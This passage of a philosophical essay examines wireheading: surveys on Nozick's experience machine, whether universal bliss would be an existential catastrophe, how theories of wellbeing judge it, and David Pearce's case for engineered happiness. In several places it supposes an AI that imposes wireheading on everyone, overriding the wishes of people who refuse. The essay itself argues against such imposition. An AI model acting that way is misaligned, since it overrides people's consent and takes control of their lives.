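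About 55 percent chose the machine, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's original. According to Weijers's 2018 slides, clearing up the wording added about 16 percentage points, deciding for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added 12 more. If the last step isolates status quo bias, the bias accounts for less than a third of the change. (Deciding for a stranger probably weakens it too, so its full share may be larger.)

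The majority's preference for the machine doesn't show that the students thought only pleasure matters. Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's machine is far more enjoyable than his real life. Someone can value reality for its own sake and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's figures fit this reading, since far more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

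Rowland therefore made the two lives in the story equally happy and asked 81 people online which one Boris should choose. This time 73 of them, or 90 percent, said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The weakness of this version is that Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality. Even a person who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters should therefore pick reality, on the small chance that it matters too. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. The survey is decent evidence that people value reality somewhat, but it doesn't measure how much pleasure they would give up for it.

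### When everyone else has gone in

Weijers's 2018 slides include a second version of the updated story, which he gave to 101 Americans. In this version, all the respondents' family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and the respondents would never meet them again whether or not they went in themselves. If they did go in, they would seem to meet improved versions of these people. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 percent.

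Much of what people value in reality is other people, so if a society took up wireheading voluntarily, it might be hard to stop after only some of its members had done it. The respondents only imagined losing other people, and actually losing them may matter more to them.

People who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept Weijers's first version, as were people interested in virtual reality. He calls this analysis "fishing" because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. Neither link was significant in the second survey. If the link with depression is real, the people most willing to enter are also those whose happiness scores an AI could raise the most.

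### Pleasure without a simulated world

Most of these surveys offer an illusion, which wireheading in the strict sense does not. Hindriks and Douven tested something closer to wireheading by replacing the machine with a pill that makes a person feel very good without changing her perception of the world. While 29 percent would enter their version of the machine, 53 percent would take the pill, and 89 percent would take a different pill that improves overall functioning.

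The pill resembles the mildest outcome of Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie. About half would take it, which suggests that people mind unearned pleasure less than a false world. But they may also trust a pill more because it is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. The preference for better functioning is easier to interpret. Nearly everyone wanted help with living, which is presumably what the AI's makers in the wireheading scenario wanted it to give them.

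In 2021 Kelly Inglis published a study, conducted at a Chinese university, that asked participants about what she called the universal pure pleasure machine. Every sentient being would be connected to the machine, which would provide a constant high like that of heroin, without a simulated world. Only 5.3 percent of participants said this was a good future that we should desire to achieve.

Of these questions, hers is the closest to an AI that wireheads everyone, and it got the clearest answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the first such study at a Chinese university, so the result is also some evidence that people outside English-speaking countries dislike artificial bliss too. The result can't be used to compare cultures, because she changed both the question and the country. The encyclopedia article adds that some respondents may have imagined the high as boring,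 which the story rules out, or may have been disgusted by anything like heroin. Because the question was about the whole world, people may also have judged whether the future was morally right instead of whether it would be good for those living in it.

### Wishes, welfare and behaviour

These surveys ask what people would choose, so they bear only indirectly on an AI that imposes such a life. Even the 68 percent acceptance in Weijers's most favourable version leaves 32 percent who would refuse. If the whole world answered like that sample, which is a large assumption, an AI that connected everyone would override the wishes of about 2.6 billion people. It would also wrong many of those who said yes, because they agreed to a machine full of adventures rather than an electrode, and people can want something without consenting to have it forced on them.

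People are entitled to turn down an operation for poor reasons, so a woman's refusal to have her brain altered still counts even if she refuses only because she is used to her life. This status quo bias matters more to whether the altered life would be good for her. It is a reason to discount some refusals as evidence on that question, but it doesn't show that the people who refused were wrong, and a majority can be mistaken whether it accepts or refuses.

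The surveys are least reliable as forecasts of behaviour. Basil Smith argued that people filling in a questionnaire can't feel what they would feel if they faced the decision. The encyclopedia article treats this detachment as an advantage, since a calm person is likely to judge better. That is reasonable for finding out what is valuable, but a forecast has to account for people who are in pain, lonely or curious.

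A real offer would probably also come in smaller steps. Most of the surveys present a single, permanent choice, but even Nozick did not object to limited doses of the machine's pleasures. Portenoy's patient accepted an electrode to treat her pain, which is much easier to agree to than spending whole days turning a dial.

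## Whether a wireheaded humanity would be a catastrophe

Whether a wireheaded humanity would be a catastrophe depends on what makes a life good, which philosophers disagree about, so surveys can't settle it. Philosophers agree much more closely on what an existential catastrophe is.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes an existential risk as a threat of either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls the two definitions essentially equivalent. Ord's definition doesn't need to mention extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

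Neither definition requires anyone to die. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) includes unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Bostrom's nearest category is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches almost the highest possible level of technology but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". This means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and nobody can feasibly fix the flaw. One of his examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient, which could describe a humanity kept in bliss for ever.

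A temporary disaster is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* classes even a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Ten years of universal wireheading would be endurable in the same sense.

But a disaster can be an existential catastrophe even if it isn't certain to last. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. Humanity could still reach the best possible future, yet she thinks this should count as an existential catastrophe. She therefore suggests measuring potential by expected value, the sum of each possible future's value times its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 points, a wireheaded one is worth 5, and a wireheaded humanity has a 1 percent chance of recovering. Its future then has an expected value of about 6 points, so humanity has lost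 about 94 percent of its potential.

The 5 points assigned to a wireheaded future are the controversial figure. If that future were worth 95 points, humanity would have lost very little. Bostrom accepts that identifying a flawed realization, unlike identifying extinction, requires a value judgement.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also covers machines, because he uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If an AI kept people in bliss on Earth and filled the galaxy with flourishing machine minds, most of humanity's potential would survive, so this would not be an existential catastrophe in his sense, even if the outcome were bad for the people.

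### Four versions under four theories

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets out three main accounts of wellbeing. Hedonism counts only how a life feels. Desire theories count whether people get what they want. Objective list theories count things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, usually along with pleasure. Today the three have similar practical implications, because money, health and education improve wellbeing on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to diverge once a civilisation can design minds, since it could then supply pleasure without friendship, or satisfied desires without pleasure.

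Views centred on autonomy and consent ask a different question, which is whether anyone had the right to change a person in this way.

The table compares four versions of wireheading with an ordinary good life.

| Version | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective lists | Autonomy and consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion without pleasure | Bad | Disputed | Bad | Wrong if imposed, disputed if chosen |
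| One unending pleasure | Mostly good, disputed | Disputed | Mostly bad, disputed | Wrong if imposed, disputed if chosen |
| Rich simulated lives | Mostly good, disputed | Mostly bad, disputed | Disputed | Wrong if imposed, disputed if chosen |
| Rewritten desires, then satisfied | Depends on how it feels | Disputed | Bad if the new desires are trivial | Wrong if imposed, disputed if chosen |

Hedonists disagree about the value of unending pleasure because they disagree about whether all pleasures are alike. Jeremy Bentham cared only about how much pleasure there was. John Stuart Mill thought some kinds were higher than others, so that a dissatisfied human being is better off than a satisfied pig, and he might have counted electrode bliss among the lower kinds. Most hedonists have no objection to a simulation that feels like a good life. But Fred Feldman has described a form of hedonism in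 which pleasure consists in being pleased about something, and is worth more if that thing is true. On this view, a woman delighted with the novel she wrote in a simulation would be worse off than an equally delighted real novelist.

Derek Parfit imagined a case that fits compulsion without pleasure almost exactly. He gives someone an addictive drug that brings her no pleasure but makes her wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which he always supplies. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, he has greatly improved hers. Parfit found it more plausible to count only desires about how one's life as a whole should go. On that view, the drug wouldn't improve most people's lives, because most people don't want to be addicts, even with a guaranteed supply.

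Desire theorists disagree about which desires count in judging how well a wireheaded person's life is going. Suppose a woman wanted to raise children and finish a doctorate but, once wireheaded, wants only for the pleasure to continue. Her life is going very well judged by her present desires, but very badly judged by her earlier ones. Some theorists would ask what she would want if she were fully informed, but hedonists and their critics disagree about that too.

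According to desire theories, a simulated life usually goes badly because what a person wants has to actually happen. Chris Heathwood, however, has defended a version in which it is enough for the person to believe it has happened. A shared simulation would do better than a private one, since a person who wants friends has them if the other characters are real people.

Desire theorists disagree most about cases where people's desires are rewritten. Muehlhauser and Helm describe people who want only to lie on the ground. These people have excellent lives if satisfying any desire makes a life better, so many desire theorists exclude desires that someone else has implanted. But that would also exclude desires people learn from their parents. Theorists could instead exclude only desires that were implanted for the wrong reason, such as being easy to satisfy.

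On objective list theories, unending pleasure supplies one good and almost none of the others. How bad that is depends on whether the goods add up or multiply. Suppose a life scores 1 for pleasure and 0.1 each for knowledge, friendship and achievement. Averaging the scores gives 0.325, about a third of the possible value, while multiplying them gives 0.001, almost none of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it plausible that the value of whole futures multiplies. In their toy model with five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03.

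A simulation can include real appreciation of music and real effort, but much of what people believe there is false. Objective list theorists therefore judge it differently depending on which goods are on their list and whether other people are in the simulation too. Rewritten desires are less of a problem for them, because if the AI made people want learning and friendship and then provided both, those people's lives would go well by their standards.

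Views centred on consent imply that an AI wrongs people if it imposes any of these lives on them, even if they enjoy it. The dispute is about people who choose such a life. Many liberals would let an adult have an irreversible operation, but Mill argued that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include giving up one's freedom for good. A person in a compulsion or an unending pleasure has given up nearly all of their freedom. Someone in a simulation still makes choices about unreal events, and philosophers disagree about how much autonomy that leaves. Harry Frankfurt thought autonomy depends on whether a person endorses the desires she acts on, regardless of how she came to have them. People with rewritten desires would pass that test, but philosophers who think the history matters would say that the AI is still acting through them.

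### The case for engineered bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce makes the best-known case for engineering happiness in *Wirehead Hedonism* (1999), but he rejects crude wireheading. He thinks biotechnology could abolish suffering within a few centuries. In his view, people don't take this seriously because they picture the drugged citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* or the rat pressing a lever to stimulate its brain, both of which he finds degrading. He considers drugs and electrodes at best "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" until people can be born with a capacity for lasting happiness.

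Pearce's strongest argument is that improving people's circumstances doesn't make them happier for long. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* connects this with Mill, who realised that achieving all his aims wouldn't make him happy. Pearce thinks Mill's instincts were right. Natural selection favoured restless, discontented ancestors, so each person has a set-point, a usual mood they return to after good or bad news. If that is true, an AI told to make people happy would achieve little by curing diseases and ending poverty, and would have to alter their brains.

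The argument that people's mood returns to a fixed set-point is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks the AI should simply improve people's lives. But set-points are probably less fixed than the argument requires. Chronic pain and long unemployment can lower people's mood for years, so removing them should help.

Pearce also doesn't want everyone fixed at maximum pleasure. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *David Pearce* describes his ideal as "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". Suppose moods now range from −10 to 10, and a burnt hand feels like −8 and a friend's visit like 5. Pearce would move the whole range up, perhaps to between 50 and 70. The burn might then feel like 52 and the visit like 65. People would still pull their hands from the fire and look forward to seeing their friends, whereas someone wired permanently to 70 would have no reason to do either.

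Critics fear that a happy society would stagnate. Pearce replies that drugs that raise dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding, so a happier future might be more varied than the present. He also hopes for safe drugs related to Ecstasy that would make people more loving. These are conjectures. His claim that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring is weaker than he makes it sound, because the main evidence is lever-pressing by animals, which may show wanting rather than pleasure, a distinction he discusses in the same essay.

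The people Pearce describes would have friends, projects and knowledge, so they do well on all three accounts of wellbeing. The objection from consent is also weaker when the change is in a child's genes, because nobody consents to the genes they are born with. For people already alive, he asks whether we may force others to suffer once suffering is optional. We surely may not, but that is a reason to offer people the treatment, and it doesn't entitle an AI to impose it on those who refuse.

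Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, is more willing to defend wireheading by name. He defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture so that they are always happy, and complains that people use them to make hedonism look absurd without considering the best case for them. He accepts that current methods have pitfalls and proposes a system for avoiding them while systematically exploring possible states of consciousness. If this worked, people could have unending pleasure without being limited to one kind, which would partly satisfy Mill. But an AI scored only on happiness would have no reason to keep exploring once it had found the state with the highest score.

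Suffering-focused views, which hold that reducing suffering matters more than adding good things, provide a different defence. Suppose an ordinary life contains 100 units of good and 20 of suffering, while a wireheaded one contains 60 units of good and no suffering. The ordinary life is better, by 80 to 60, if the two count equally, but the wireheaded life is better, by 60 to 40, if each unit of suffering counts three times as much as a unit of good. On these invented figures, anyone who thinks suffering counts more than twice as much as good should prefer the wireheaded life.

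This defence applies only to versions of wireheading that end suffering, and a person trapped in a craving may suffer a great deal. The defence also leaves out animals. An AI that cared only about human happiness might keep farms running to feed wireheaded people. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering on farms, where tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

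The best reply is that there are other ways to end suffering. An AI that could wirehead everyone could presumably cure depression and chronic pain and leave the rest of people's lives alone. This wouldn't satisfy Pearce, a negative utilitarian, who seeks to minimise suffering above all. In a 2025 discussion on his site, HedWeb, he writes that negative utilitarians want to eliminate even disappointment and boredom. But his own gradients of bliss would also eliminate these, without taking away everything else people value. Wireheading is therefore hard to justify as a remedy for suffering unless nothing better is available.

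### Why a hedonist might also object

Even hedonists have a reason to object to wireheading if they want as much pleasure as possible. In the earlier example, one wireheaded person used as much power as a hundred minimal artificial minds, each feeling as much pleasure as that person. Wireheading humans instead of making hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would then give up 99 percent of the available pleasure.

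The loss is far greater if the AI keeps its wireheads on Earth. Bostrom estimates that Earth could support at least 10^16 human lives over the next billion years, while computers throughout the reachable universe could support the equivalent of at least 10^52. Even if each wireheaded life contained a million times as much pleasure as an ordinary one, the total would equal the pleasure in only 10^22 ordinary lives. The computers could provide 10^30 times as much, even if each life they supported was only as happy as an ordinary one.

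Human brains may also limit how intense pleasure can be. Dostoevsky wrote of moments of bliss during his epilepsy for which one might give up ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating, but they point out that nobody knows what larger or more complex minds could feel.

On this reasoning, a permanently wireheaded humanity is an existential catastrophe even if hedonism is true. But the same reasoning also applies to a free and flourishing humanity. The EA Forum entry on dystopia says that, for a classical utilitarian, a world where everyone lives as well as the most privileged people do today might count as a dystopia if it were permanent, because most of the attainable value would be lost. The hedonist is therefore objecting to spending resources on human beings at all, which gives no reason to prefer free people to wireheaded ones. The objection also doesn't imply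 that the wireheads' lives are poor. A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value needn't be barren or hollow.

The objection also assumes that the total amount of pleasure matters. A hedonist who cares only about the people who already exist would see no benefit in replacing them with hedonium, and could be entirely satisfied with wireheading them.

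The value of hedonium is just as disputed. A hedonist who wants the most total pleasure would consider it the best possible use of matter. Pearce treats this as an embarrassment for classical utilitarianism, because the theory would oblige a superintelligence to destroy even a blissful civilisation if its matter could produce more pleasure as hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future of "happiness machines" would lose almost everything of value if an objective list theory of wellbeing is correct. They add that if only experience matters, it would be a mistake to spend resources on rich human lives instead.

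Hedonium might also feel nothing. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without consciousness replace people, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. An AI that filled the galaxy with hedonium could bring about a similar outcome with nobody left to notice, whereas wireheaded humans would at least be known to have feelings. And if variety matters, a trillion copies of one experience may be worth little more than a single copy.

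### Compared with extinction and great suffering

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of dying out from the state of being extinct, which helps in ranking wireheading against extinction. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that dying out involves. Further-loss views also count the loss of what would have followed, such as future happy lives or the completion of science.

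Most people on both sides would probably rather an AI kept everyone in unending pleasure than killed everyone. On an equivalence view, wireheading avoids the deaths. On a further-loss view, it loses the same science and art as extinction does, but keeps some pleasure and perhaps a small chance of recovery. The usual ranking, from best to worst, is wireheading, extinction, then a future of great suffering.

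Several premises change this ranking. If people died out because they all freely decided not to have children, then on an equivalence view nothing would be bad about it, and imposed wireheading would be worse. If pleasure is worthless without knowledge, friendship or freedom, then unending pleasure without them is worth no more than extinction. Someone who also thinks that such a life is degrading, or that the AI wrongs people for as long as it keeps them wireheaded, could rank wireheading below a painless extinction.

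How bad wireheading would be also depends on its form. Compulsion without pleasure belongs near the bottom of the ranking if the craving is painful, because people would be suffering greatly, even though they might smile and ask for more.

For a strict negative utilitarian, painless wireheading and painless extinction are equally good, since neither contains suffering. Extinction might be slightly better because no equipment could fail later and leave people in withdrawal. Greaves mentions others who think early extinction would be good because humans harm other species. People with this view would have less reason to prefer extinction if wireheaded people no longer farmed animals.

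A hedonist who wants the largest total of pleasure would prefer human extinction to wireheading if the AI then filled the galaxy with hedonium, but would prefer wireheading if the AI killed everyone and made paperclips.

On nearly every view, a future of great suffering is worse than a wireheaded one, at least if nothing relieves the suffering, but there is less agreement about milder suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the present world as a moral catastrophe, yet many people who value freedom or knowledge would rather keep it as it is forever than exchange it for permanent bliss.

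### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Someone who is unsure which theory is right can assign each a credence, or degree of belief, and average the value of each outcome across the theories, weighted by credence. In an invented example, a person has a credence of 30 percent in hedonism, 50 percent in an objective list and 20 percent in a view centred on autonomy. She is choosing between a free future and a future of unending pleasure for everyone. On each theory, she gives extinction a value of 0 and the free future a value of 1.

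| Outcome | Hedonism (30%) | Objective list (50%) | Autonomy (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wireheading | 5 | 0.1 | −1 | 1.35 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who is 70 percent confident in theories that rate wireheading far below a free future can still end up ranking wireheading higher. This can happen if she sets the difference in value between extinction and a free future to 1 on every theory. If wireheading is then 5 above extinction on hedonism, that value can outweigh the low ratings from the other theories.

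She could instead score each theory's outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under hedonism, wireheading then scores 1 and the free future 0.2. Under the objective list theory, they score 0.1 and 1, as before. Under the autonomy view, wireheading is the worst outcome and scores 0, while the free future scores 1. With the same credences and theories, the averages are now 0.76 for the free future and 0.35 for wireheading, so she should reject wireheading.

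The method that rejects wireheading has a serious flaw. Suppose she learns that hedonium is also possible, and that it is worth a million on hedonism's original scale. The difference between wireheading and a free future then shrinks from 0.8 to 0.000004 on hedonism's new scale, so hedonism has almost no influence on a choice that doesn't involve hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar objection. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, a theory on which using all of it is valuable would have lost nearly all its influence over ordinary choices, just because there was more at stake.

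Moorhouse and MacAskill try several methods on an example of their own. A safe option gives a 90 percent chance of a pleasant but modest utopia. A risky one gives a 70 percent chance of an excellent future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Fixing extinction and the best future at the same values on every theory strongly favours the safe option. Adjusting each theory for how widely its values vary makes the two options almost equal. Comparing the theories in pairs, according to what they seem to agree on, favours the risky option. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which method is right.

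Anyone with any credence in hedonism thinks wireheading might be very good, so they can't apply Bostrom's simpler rule of treating something as bad if it might be bad and certainly isn't good.

His other, more useful suggestion is that people who don't know what is ultimately valuable should preserve their ability to find out and act on what they learn. Permanent wireheading would destroy that ability, whereas a free humanity that became convinced of hedonism could still choose wireheading later. Even a hedonist would lose little by waiting, since a thousand-year delay is only a millionth of a billion-year future.

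People in pain during those thousand years would lose much more, and on a suffering-focused view their pain counts for more. But any of them who wanted the treatment could have it without waiting for everyone else to agree, as long as nobody made it compulsory or impossible to undo.
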